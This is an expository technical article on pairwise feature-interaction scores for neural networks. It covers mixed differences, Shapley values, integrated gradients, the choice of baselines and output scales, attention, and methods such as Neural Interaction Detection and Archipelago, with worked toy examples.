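# Pairwise feature-interaction scores for neural networks: how they are computed, tested and compared with attention

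## What it means for two inputs to matter jointly

A pairwise feature-interaction score, or pair score, measures how strongly two inputs to a neural network jointly affect one of its outputs, beyond what each input contributes alone. The inputs can be two words of a sentence, two patches of an image, two columns of a table or two residues of a protein. Most explanations of a single prediction give each input one importance score, which is easy to read but leaves out effects that inputs have only in combination. Negation is the usual example. In a model that rates how favourable a film review is, the effect of "not" depends on whether "good" or "bad" follows it. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) argue in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that a network needs fixing if this interaction can't be detected in it.

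The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together should divide it. Much of the theory carries over to neural networks if the inputs are treated as the players and the network's output as the earnings. In 1999 Grabisch and Roubens observed, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, that a player's share is an average of what the player adds to the various possible groups, so it does not show which players need one another. They knew of no existing measure that did. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal later wrote, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, that the game theorist Owen probably made the first attempt. Two other researchers rediscovered his index after twenty years.

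### A network as a function of its inputs

To explain one prediction, we can treat a trained network as a function $f$ that takes a text, an image or a row of a table and returns a number, such as the score for "favourable review". Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. In the examples below, every word is one token.

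The obvious way to find out what a word contributes is to remove it and see how the output changes. A network usually needs something in every position, so removing an input in practice means replacing it with a stand-in, or baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a vector of zeros, a word from outside the vocabulary, or the input's average value over the training data. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 explanation methods rely on this kind of removal and differ only in how they remove inputs, which model behaviour they examine, and how they condense the results into scores. The baseline affects every score that follows, and the next section covers how to choose it.

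Once the stand-in is fixed, the value function $v$ gives the model's output for any subset $S$ of the set $N$ of all $n$ inputs, with the inputs in $S$ kept and the rest replaced by stand-ins. The actual prediction is $v(N)$, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the output with every input replaced. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ such values, which is more than a million for twenty words. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in the game-theoretic methods, because it determines what the absence of an input means.

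### One score per input

A first-order attribution boils all this down to one number per input. The best-known rule is the Shapley value. Start with every input removed, restore the inputs one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output changes when input $i$ comes in. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

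The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The scores of all inputs add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, the whole change in output. Interchangeable inputs get equal scores, and an input that never changes the output gets zero. An input's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model, and no other rule has all four properties.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, uses derivatives instead of removals. A derivative at the input itself is not enough. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, although $x$ is plainly what raised the output. The method therefore adds up derivatives along the whole straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

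$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores, too, add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, but they can differ from the Shapley values. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought that preferring either answer was somewhat subjective.

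### "Not good"

An invented sentiment model scores the two-word text "not good" at −2. It scores "good" alone at +3, "not" alone at −1, and the text with both words removed at 0.

The quantity at the bottom of nearly every pair score is the mixed difference. For two inputs $i$ and $j$, and a set $T$ of other inputs that stay in place throughout (the context), it is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

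Here the text has no other words, so $T$ is empty and the mixed difference is −2 − 3 − (−1) + 0 = −4. Longer texts have many possible contexts $T$, and a later section covers how to average over them.

The mixed difference is easier to interpret when its four terms are grouped in pairs. On its own, "good" raises the score by 3. Next to "not", it lowers the score by 1, from −1 to −2, so its effect changes by −4. The effect of "not" also changes by −4, from −1 on its own to −5 next to "good". The mixed difference is always the same from either side, so it doesn't show which input modifies the other. If two inputs act independently, each has the same effect whether or not the other is present, and the mixed difference is zero.

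Now the Shapley values. There are only two orders in which to restore two words. "Good" contributes +3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, an average of +1. "Not" contributes −1 or −5, an average of −3. The two add up to −2, as they should. But a quite different model, one that simply adds +1 for "good" and −3 for "not", has exactly the same Shapley values:

| Words in place | Model with negation | Model that only adds |
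|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | +3 | +1 |
| "not" | −1 | −3 |
| "not good" | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley value of "good" | +1 | +1 |
| Shapley value of "not" | −3 | −3 |
| Mixed difference | −4 | 0 |

A reader who has only the two single scores will take "good" for a mildly favourable word in both models. In the first model it is strongly favourable alone and unfavourable after "not", and nothing in +1 and −3 gives that away. With two inputs it is easy to see where the information went: each Shapley value is the input's effect on its own plus half of the mixed difference. "Good" gets 3 − 2 and "not" gets −1 − 2. Integrated gradients does no better here. The simplest smooth function through the four values is $3x_1-x_2-4x_1x_2$, with $x_1$ for "good" and $x_2$ for "not", and from a baseline of zero it also yields +1 and −3. (A real network may behave differently between the four points,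 in which case its integrated gradients will differ as well.)

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives a starker example, a network that computes "exclusive or". Its output is high only when exactly one of two switches is on. The output is low when both switches are off because neither has an effect, and it is also low when both are on because their positive effects cancel. Integrated gradients assigns the same scores in both cases. A pair score distinguishes them, since only the second contains a negative interaction.

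Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, labels each input by comparing its effect on its own with its effect in context. The other inputs may leave the effect unchanged, amplify it, make it redundant, switch it off ("gated") or reverse it. By these rules, "good" in the example is reversed and "not" is amplified, although they share one mixed difference of −4. In models fitted to real data, Oh found that 45 to 57% of pairs of table entries with nearly identical Shapley-based scores had different labels.

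### Reading the sign

By convention, a positive pair score indicates synergy, meaning that the joint effect of the two inputs on the output is greater than the sum of their separate effects. A negative score indicates redundancy, where the joint effect is less than that sum. Fujimoto and colleagues use the terms this way for players in a game, and Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) use them in *TN-SHAP-G* to ask whether two nodes of a molecular graph contribute "synergistically or redundantly".

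An interaction score compares the joint effect of two words with the sum of their separate effects, so its sign does not depend on whether the words are favourable. Janizek and colleagues examined the sentence "this movie was not bad" in two sentiment models. A transformer classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", although "bad" is a negative word. A convolutional network, an older design, classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

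The terms synergy and redundancy are reliable only when both inputs raise the output. Suppose "dull" and "boring" each score −3 alone and −4 together. The words are redundant in the ordinary sense, since each mostly repeats the other, but the mixed difference is −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +2, which the convention labels synergy. If the analyst had explained the score for "unfavourable review" instead, every sign would have flipped. The convention counts the −4 for "not good" as redundancy, even though neither word could stand in for the other.

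A negative score can therefore come from different kinds of logic. Oh gives two cases with the same score of −0.25, both with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first, the model outputs 1 if either input is above one half. Both are, so each suffices alone and the two are redundant. In the second, the model outputs 1 only if both inputs are above one half. Only one is, so its effect is gated off by the other. Oh could not tell redundant cases from gated ones using only an input's own score and the pair score, and overall accuracy in identifying the mechanism was about 50%. Adding the sign of the partner's own effect raised accuracy to between 91 and 94%. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) notes that an averaged pair score of zero or less does not distinguish redundancy from antagonism, and therefore scores redundancy separately by checking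 whether either input alone nearly suffices. The simplest precaution is to look at the four outputs behind a mixed difference before interpreting its sign.

### Correlation, joint effects and the flow of information

A joint effect on the output is different from a correlation between the inputs, which is a property of the data and doesn't depend on the model. If two columns of a table always hold the same number and a model just adds them, the columns are perfectly correlated, but their mixed difference with a fixed stand-in is zero. If a model instead multiplies two unrelated inputs, their mixed difference is 1 when both equal 1 and the stand-in is 0.

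König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, use a model of house prices to distinguish interactions between features from dependencies in the data. Longitude and latitude interact, since each is of limited use alone but together they fix the exact location and are highly predictive. Proximity to the ocean is useful alone but replaceable, because it depends on the coordinates, which already determine it. The effects of interaction and dependence can cancel, as two of their examples show. In one, the target is the sum of two unrelated variables. In the other, the variables are correlated and the target also contains their product. In both, each variable alone explains half of the target's variance and the two together explain all of it, so even a strong interaction cannot be detected from these figures.

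Correlation between inputs can also affect a pair score through the value function. Some methods handle a missing input by averaging over the values that are plausible given the inputs still present, rather than replacing it with a fixed value. Suppose that, in the earlier model that adds two identical columns, both columns hold 1 and their average is 0. Either column determines the other, so either alone yields the full output of 2, and the mixed difference becomes 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, even though the model contains no interaction. Sarpong and Commey caution that an attribution describes the model relative to a chosen reference, and that it becomes a causal claim about the world only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

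Information flow inside a network is a separate matter, and it is easiest to see in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues) that includes information about the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, each layer in two steps. In the attention step, the layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. It compares the query $q_i$ of position $i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ and converts the results into positive attention weights that sum to one. The weight that $i$ gives to $j$ is $a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key. Position $i$ then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several such comparisons, known as heads, in parallel;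 the original model had eight per layer. The feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately, so positions exchange information only through attention. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

An attention weight measures how much one position takes from another in one head of one layer, whereas a mixed difference compares four outputs of the whole model. Suppose the last position gives large attention weights to "not" and "good", these weights stay the same when a word is removed, and the rest of the model only adds up what arrives. The mixed difference is then zero even though both weights are large. If the feed-forward step at the last position instead combines the two contributions non-additively, the mixed difference can be large even though "not" and "good" give each other no weight. How often attention weights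 in trained transformers correspond to joint effects is an empirical question, covered in the later sections on attention.

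## Choosing the output, the units and the baseline

The mixed difference of −4 for "not good" came from an invented model that returned a single number for any set of words. With a real network, the analyst first has to choose which number to use as the output, what counts as one input, and what replaces removed inputs. These choices can change the size of a pair score and even its sign.

### The output

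A classifier computes an unbounded number for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit is enough. If $p$ is the probability of one class, its logit is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds, so a logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5. Suppose the logit for "favourable review" is $2a+2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the first and second word are in place and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the loss, $-\log p$, which is the training penalty when "favourable" is the right answer.

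| Words in place | Logit | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| One of the two | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| Both | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Mixed difference | 0 | −0.280 | +0.457 |

In logits, the words act independently. In probabilities, the mixed difference is 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5, or about −0.28, because the first word already raises the probability by 0.381 and the second can add at most 0.119. This interaction comes entirely from the choice of scale. An interaction in logits can also disappear in probabilities. For example, the probabilities 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 have a mixed difference of zero, but their logits have one of +0.50. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore defines the absence of interaction separately for differences in probability, log probabilities and log odds.

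For classifiers, *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining logits where possible, since probabilities are rarely additive, while models such as logistic regression add up evidence in log odds. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) also explains a class logit, using its method, Archipelago. If a model has three or more classes, a strong interaction in one logit may not affect the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. Explaining the difference between two classes' logits avoids this problem.

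Probabilities are the better choice if a decision depends on them, as when a bank rejects every applicant above a certain risk. They also have a fixed range, and *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) converted logits to probabilities to make scores comparable across sentences. Scores computed on the loss show which pairs the model needs to get the right answer, and they can be computed only when that answer is known.

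A generated answer is a text, so something has to turn it into a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared several ways of doing so. One keeps the original answer fixed and averages the log probabilities of its tokens, given the altered input. The others need only the text: the model writes a new answer to each altered input, and a second model measures how similar it is to the original. Log probability gave the explanations that held up best across different tests, and the authors recommend it when it is available. BERTScore, a similarity measure, came closest to it among the text-only options. (In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, more of them found the BERTScore explanations faithful.)

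The preceding points apply to scores for single inputs. For pairs, log probability has the same ceiling problem as probability. In the table above, its mixed difference is −0.457, which is the loss's mixed difference with the sign reversed. Averaging over the answer's tokens can also make a positive interaction on one token cancel a negative one on another. With the text-only options, any randomness in the model's generated text affects all four terms of the mixed difference.

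### The units

The units of a text can be tokens, words, phrases, sentences or paragraphs, and those of an image can be pixels, patches or whole regions. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. A document of 500 tokens has 124,750 pairs of tokens, but if it has 25 sentences, it has only 300 pairs of sentences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider tokens too fine for many purposes. They score sentences first and then divide a few of them into phrases or words. This saves a lot of computation but is risky for pairs, because a sentence that matters only in combination with another may score low on its own and never be divided.

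Interaction scores are harder to interpret when the tokens belong to one word. Suppose "terrible" scores −3 and the vocabulary splits it into "terr" and "ible". If the model needs both pieces to recognise the word, their mixed difference is −3, which is a strong interaction but only reflects that the two pieces form a word. If either piece is enough, the mixed difference is −3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +3. If "terr" is enough but "ible" is not, it is zero.

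Strong but trivial pairs of this kind are possible but don't seem to be the rule. Singhvi and colleagues measured how strongly tokens interact in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that learns to fill in masked tokens. In English, German and Turkish, adjacent tokens from the same word interacted less on average than adjacent tokens in general. They explain this by saying that the rest of the word makes a missing piece easy to guess. By contrast, in BERT, another model that fills in masked tokens, words within idioms such as "break a leg" interacted more than average. In GPT-2, which writes from left to right, this held mainly for words further apart and further from the word to be predicted.

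Merging tokens into words removes the trivial pairs, but it also changes the other scores. Suppose that "terrible" adds −3 to the output, "not terrible" adds +1, and the tokens "not", "terr" and "ible" have no effect unless "terr" and "ible" are both present. The mixed difference between the words "not" and "terrible" is then +4. The mixed difference between the tokens "not" and "terr" is +4 if "ible" stays in place and 0 if it is masked. Scores for different units are therefore not comparable, even for the same text and model.

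Singhvi and colleagues found that interactions in both BERT and GPT-2 weaken as tokens get further apart, so a raw ranking tends to favour neighbouring tokens. They compared token pairs in idioms and grammatical relations only with other pairs at the same distance.

### The baseline

There are four common ways to remove a word. Deleting it can leave natural text, as when "not good" becomes "good", but it moves later words up a position and makes many sentences ungrammatical. Replacing it with a mask token keeps the positions intact, and models like BERT are trained with mask tokens, though usually in only a small share of each text. The third way is to replace the token's vector with a neutral one, such as zeros. The fourth is to average the output over many replacement words, drawn either at random or to fit the remaining words.

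Unnatural inputs can create interactions that natural text would not show. Suppose a sentiment model simply adds up the effects of single words, but its logit drops by 2 whenever two or more words are masked, because its training data contained no such texts. If all other words stay in place, only the f(neither) term of the mixed difference contains two masks. Every pair of words then gets a score of −2, although no two words interact in unmasked text. A drop that grew by the same amount with each mask would cancel out, because the terms with 0 and 2 masks are added and the two terms with 1 mask are subtracted.

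Real models shift in this way. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image model that correctly recognised a brain tumour but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, leaving the tumour visible. They also studied the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, and in tree-based models for tabular data, and found that it depended strongly on the share of inputs removed. Other replacement values helped in some cases but not in others. A simple linear correction of the logits often worked as well as or better than retraining the model on masked inputs.

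Sridhar and colleagues tested the correction on first-order attributions. A single correction is less promising for pair scores, because its constant part cancels in the mixed difference and the rest only rescales and recombines the different classes' scores. Sridhar and colleagues had better results with separate corrections for different shares of masked inputs, which could in principle remove a jump like the one in the example.

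In question answering, masking part of the question often makes it nonsensical, so Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, replaced words with realistic alternatives. One question depended on whether two films were both documentaries. They changed "documentary" to "romance" in the description of the first film, the second, both or neither, which gave the four inputs of a mixed difference in readable text. The model answered "yes" every time, so its answer did not depend on comparing the two words. However, someone has to write the alternatives, and the result holds only relative to them.

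Even a harmless-looking baseline can distort a score. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, consider the function $w(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$ at $x_p=3$ and $x_q=4$, where its value is $w$. With the baseline (2, 3), which switches the product off, the mixed difference is $w-0-0+0=w$. With the baseline (1, 1), it becomes

$$w-(-2w)-(-w)+2w=6w$$

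For a product like this, the score is $w$ multiplied by both inputs' distances from their baselines, which are 2 and 3 here. The score is therefore zero whenever either input equals its baseline.

A poor baseline can also turn an interaction among three inputs into an apparent interaction between two. Suppose a network recognises a bird from its forehead, eyes and beak together. If the analyst only blurs the forehead, part of the effect survives and shows up as an interaction between eyes and beak. Ren and colleagues compared the strength of the interactions that remained or newly appeared after masking with the strength of the original ones, so lower ratios are better:

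| Baseline | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Plausible replacements | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Baseline learned by their method | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The average was the best of the simple baselines for digits and the worst for photographs. The paper's own method did best on both, but it searches for baselines that yield few and weak interactions, which is close to what the ratio measures. A baseline chosen to minimise interactions may understate how much a network relies on them.

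When a word is replaced with another plausible word, the new word's meaning can affect the score. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, examined a BERT model that classifies "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. The model gave "script is fun but vague" an 82% probability of being negative, which fell to 71% when "script" was changed back to "plot". It gave "practice is fun but brief" a probability of 51%, which fell to 3% when "practice" was changed back to "plot". The apparent effect of "plot" was −11 points with the first set of replacements and −48 with the second. Averaging over many replacements evens out these differences but requires more model runs, and Lu suggests favouring replacements that carry no information about the label. If the replacements depend on the words still present, correlations between inputs can also produce pair scores, as in the earlier example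 of two identical columns.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline needs only one model evaluation per set of inputs, but that tabular data rarely has a neutral value, and zero, mean and median can give quite different attributions. Heidari and Rabusseau tried three baselines on 30 small molecular graphs. With all-ones vectors as the baseline, the outputs varied about 30 times as much across sets of nodes as with average values. Their method also estimated pair scores less accurately. The similarity between estimated and exact pair scores for the same baseline fell from about 0.87 to 0.72, while for single-node scores it stayed above 0.97. These similarities measure estimation error, so they don't show how much the exact scores changed between baselines. The simplest way to check that is to repeat the calculation with a second reasonable baseline and see which pairs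 keep their sign and rank.

### One prediction or the whole model

So far, each pair score has belonged to one prediction. Some methods instead look for interactions in the model as a whole. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, read them directly from the weights of a trained network. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, is meant for simple feedforward networks, in which each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. Two inputs can interact only if they meet in some hidden unit, and the method scores their meetings in the first layer:

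$$\omega_{ij}=\sum_s z_s\,\min\bigl(|W_{si}|,|W_{sj}|\bigr)$$

Here $W_{si}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $s$. The factor $z_s$ measures how much the unit can influence the output. It is calculated by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, then adding up the results. If a unit has weights of 2 and 0.5 for the two inputs and an influence of 3, it contributes $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. The minimum makes the contribution zero when either input has no connection to the unit, and it worked better in tests than other kinds of average.

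Tsang and colleagues tested the method on ten artificial functions whose interactions they knew. It ranked a truly interacting pair above a non-interacting one 92% of the time on average, compared with 87% for the best of four older statistical methods. On Californian house prices, it found a strong interaction between longitude and latitude. The network sometimes used shared hidden units to represent the separate effects of single inputs, which produced spurious interactions. Giving each input its own small network reduced this problem on two of the functions but worsened the results on another, because the small networks absorbed part of a real interaction. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) later used tools from topology to develop another measure based on the network's connections.

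The formula for $\omega_{ij}$ does not contain the input $x$, so the score needs no baseline, but it does not show whether two inputs interact in a particular case. For a network that computes $\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$, the score is 1 for every input. With a baseline of zero, the mixed difference is 1 at (1, 1) but 0 at (0.4, 0.4), where the hidden unit's output stays at zero. The score also has no sign, because it uses the absolute values of the weights. It requires each input to have a fixed meaning and its own weights, like a column in a table. Positions in a transformer meet neither requirement, because the word at a given position changes from text to text and the same weights apply at every position.

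Averaging the scores of many single predictions also gives a model-wide score and works for any network. However, positive and negative scores may cancel, so a pair that matters in every prediction can have an average near zero. Averaging the absolute values avoids this but loses the direction of the effect.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use first-order attributions. It is their own suggestion and not an agreed standard, but it carries over to pairs with a few additions:

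| Checklist item | What to state for pair scores |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Logit, probability, loss or answer score; one prediction or an average over many |
| 2. Units | Tokens, words or larger groups, and how pieces were merged; whether the scores keep their sign |
| 3. Baseline | The exact stand-in, and the results with a second one |
| 4. Value function | A fixed stand-in, or an average over random or plausible replacements |
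| 5. Sampling or path | Which contexts stay in place and how they are weighted, or the path for derivative-based methods such as integrated Hessians |
| 6. Axioms | Which mathematical guarantees hold, such as scores adding up to the change in output |
| 7. Approximation | Number of model evaluations, random seeds and uncertainty |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the scores change when the network's weights are randomised |
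| 9. Faithfulness and stability | The result of at least one test of each |
| 10. Known failure modes | Problems likely in this setting, such as correlated inputs or unnatural texts |

In a sample report on a credit-risk model, Sarpong and Commey note under the last item that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and that the chosen method therefore understates their joint effect. For the most important pairs, printing the four outputs used to compute the mixed difference also helps, because readers can then recompute it on another scale.

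When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both explain the same output in the same units, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring the estimation error of each. The methods disagree about the model only if all of these match.

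## Scoring a pair with a few model evaluations

The way to score a pair with the fewest model evaluations is to compute its mixed difference in one fixed context. The two obvious choices are the full context and the empty context. The full context keeps all other inputs in place, giving the score $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(N\setminus\{j\})+v(N\setminus\{i,j\})$. The empty context replaces all other inputs with stand-ins, giving $v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\emptyset)$. The two scores are the same for the two-word text "not good", because there are no other words, but they can differ a lot for longer texts.

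With the full context, at most two words are missing, so the text stays close to the original. The empty context shows the effect of two words without interference from the rest, but the model then receives texts with at most two real words, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

### Counting the model runs

A single pair takes four runs of the model. Scoring all pairs takes far fewer than four runs per pair, because most of the terms recur. In the full context, $v(N)$ is the same for every pair, and $v(N\setminus\{i\})$ is the same for every pair that includes $i$. Only the run with both inputs removed is specific to one pair. The empty context works the same way. The table gives the number of runs for the document from the previous section, which has 25 sentences or 500 tokens:

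| What to score | Runs for $n$ inputs | 25 sentences | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, one context | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One input with each of the others, one context | $2n$ | 50 | 1,000 |
| All pairs, one context | $1+n+n(n-1)/2$ | 326 | 125,251 |
| All pairs, both contexts (five or more inputs) | $n^2+n+2$ | 652 | 250,502 |
| Every possible subset | $2^n$ | 33,554,432 | about $3\times10^{150}$ |

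Without sharing runs between pairs, scoring the 300 pairs of sentences in one context would take 1,200 runs instead of 326. The runs with a single input removed (or a single input present) also give each input's individual effect, without extra runs. No run depends on the result of another, so a computer can process them in large batches. The total is still high for 500 tokens, but finding only which words interact with "not" takes 1,000 runs.

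### Three words that repeat one another

Suppose a review contains "dull", "boring" and "tedious", and a model outputs 1 for "unfavourable" if at least one of these words is present and 0 otherwise. If "tedious" is absent, the mixed difference for "dull" and "boring" is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which correctly marks them as redundant. If "tedious" is present, the output is 1 with or without the other two words, so the mixed difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

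In the full context, all three pairs score 0. The single-word effects are also 0, because removing any one of the words changes nothing. An analyst who uses only the full context will conclude that none of the three words matters, alone or in pairs, although together they determine the output. This can easily happen in long texts, which often contain the same information several times.

The empty context fails in the opposite case, when the model needs all three words. Two words without the third then have no effect, and their score is 0. The table shows both cases, along with a model that needs at least two of the three words:

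| The output is 1 if | Pair score, third word absent | Pair score, third word present |
|---|---|---|
| at least one word is in place | −1 | 0 |
| at least two words are in place | +1 | −1 |
| all three words are in place | 0 | +1 |

In the middle row, the two contexts even give opposite signs, because any one of the three words can be removed without changing the output, but once one is missing, both of the others are required.

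### Linguistic structure in text and speech models

Despite these problems, scores of this kind can reveal patterns when a researcher averages them over many texts. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, applied one to GPT-2, BERT and the speech model wav2vec 2.0. It is a simplified form of the Shapley-Taylor index, whose full version averages over contexts and belongs to the next section. A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so here $v$ is a long vector instead of a single number. The score takes the mixed difference for each entry, computes the length of the resulting vector, and divides it by the length of the original output:

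$$\frac{\lVert v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(N\setminus\{j\})+v(N\setminus\{i,j\})\rVert_2}{\lVert v(N)\rVert_2}$$

This is the full-context score if each term is one model output. The 2025 paper also describes estimating the terms by adding inputs in random orders. That would mix in other contexts, so it is not entirely clear which contexts its numbers reflect. Singhvi and colleagues call the same formula a first-order approximation in their 2024 preprint.

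The simplified score is a length, so it has no sign and can't separate synergy from redundancy. It also doesn't show which predictions the pair affects. A mixed difference of +0.3 for "bucket" and −0.3 for "ball" gives the same score as the reverse. Dividing by the length of the probability vector also distorts the score. That length is 1 if the model is certain of one token, but 0.01 if it spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 tokens, so the same mixed difference counts 100 times as much in the second case. Unlike the scores of the full index, these don't add up to the change in output. Using one fixed context can also hide interactions among repeated words.

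For text, Singhvi and colleagues used English Wikipedia sentences, cut to 20 tokens. Interactions again weakened with distance, including the distance from the pair to the token the model was predicting. Over distances of one to six tokens, average scores were roughly 0.48 to 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.21 to 0.28 in BERT.

To study syntax, they counted the grammatical links that separate two words in a sentence's parse tree. An adjective and its noun, for instance, are one link apart. They then correlated this count with the pair score, holding both distances in the text fixed. In GPT-2, every statistically significant correlation was negative, so grammatically closer words interacted more. In BERT, some correlations were negative and others positive.

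The correlations in GPT-2 range only from −0.05 to −0.09, although Singhvi and colleagues describe the relationship as strong. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks of the scores. The preprint, which used inputs of up to 50 tokens, had reported the opposite result, with syntax mattering more in BERT than in GPT-2. Since the finding changed between two versions of the same study, it is weak evidence about how either type of model handles syntax.

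The result for idioms is more convincing. In the 2025 version, words within a fixed expression interacted more than average at all the distances tested, in both GPT-2 and BERT. Expressions like "close call", whose words lose their usual meaning, also scored higher than common but literal ones like "near miss". Familiarity alone would not explain this difference, because the words in both kinds of expression often occur together.

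The speech experiment relied on the fact that neighbouring consonants shape the sound of a vowel, while many consonants are recognisable in isolation. Singhvi and colleagues took 198 English recordings, about 20 minutes in total, and replaced short stretches of sound with silence. They averaged the scores of consecutive stretches around the boundary between two speech sounds. Interactions were stronger at boundaries between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants, with averages of roughly 0.03 to 0.05. Consonants that resemble vowels, such as the first sound of "universe", tended to interact more with their neighbours than consonants like "p", which briefly block the air. Voiced consonants scored higher than their unvoiced partners in six of eight pairs, including "b" and "p".

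All of these results are correlations, as the paper acknowledges, and the models are much smaller than those in current use.

### Archipelago: two contexts and groups of inputs

Archipelago, which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses both the full and the empty context. It finds interacting pairs, merges them into groups, and scores each group's contribution to the prediction.

The detection score is the average of the two squared mixed differences:

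$$\bar\omega_{ij}=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(\Delta_{ij}v(N\setminus\{i,j\})\bigr)^2+\bigl(\Delta_{ij}v(\emptyset)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The general formula also divides each mixed difference by the distances between the two inputs and their baselines, but Tsang and colleagues set these distances to 1 for text and images. For the three repeated words, the score is ½(0 + 1) = 0.5, so the interaction no longer disappears. Squaring also prevents cancellation. In the model that needs at least two of the three words, the plain average of +1 and −1 would be 0, while Archipelago's score is 1. However, squaring removes the sign, so a model that needs all three words gets the same 0.5 as one that needs any one of them. An analyst can avoid this by keeping the two signed values, which have already been computed.

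*The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) expresses the detection score through Möbius coefficients. The Möbius coefficient of a set of inputs is the part of the output that appears only when all its members are present, after subtracting the parts that belong to smaller sets. In the empty context, the mixed difference is the pair's coefficient. In the full context, it is the sum of the coefficients of all sets that contain the pair. For the three repeated words, each pair has a coefficient of −1 and the set of all three has +1, so the sum for any pair is 0, which explains why the full context shows no interaction.

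The second step ranks all pairs by their detection scores, keeps the strongest, and merges any that overlap. If the top three pairs are "not" and "good", "good" and "plot", and "slow" and "ending", the groups are {not, good, plot} and {slow, ending}. Every other word remains on its own. Merging lets Archipelago find larger interactions without testing every set of three or more inputs. Tsang and colleagues justify merging by noting that if a larger set interacts, all pairs within it interact too. The reverse does not hold, because "good" can interact with "not" and separately with "plot" without any joint effect of all three.

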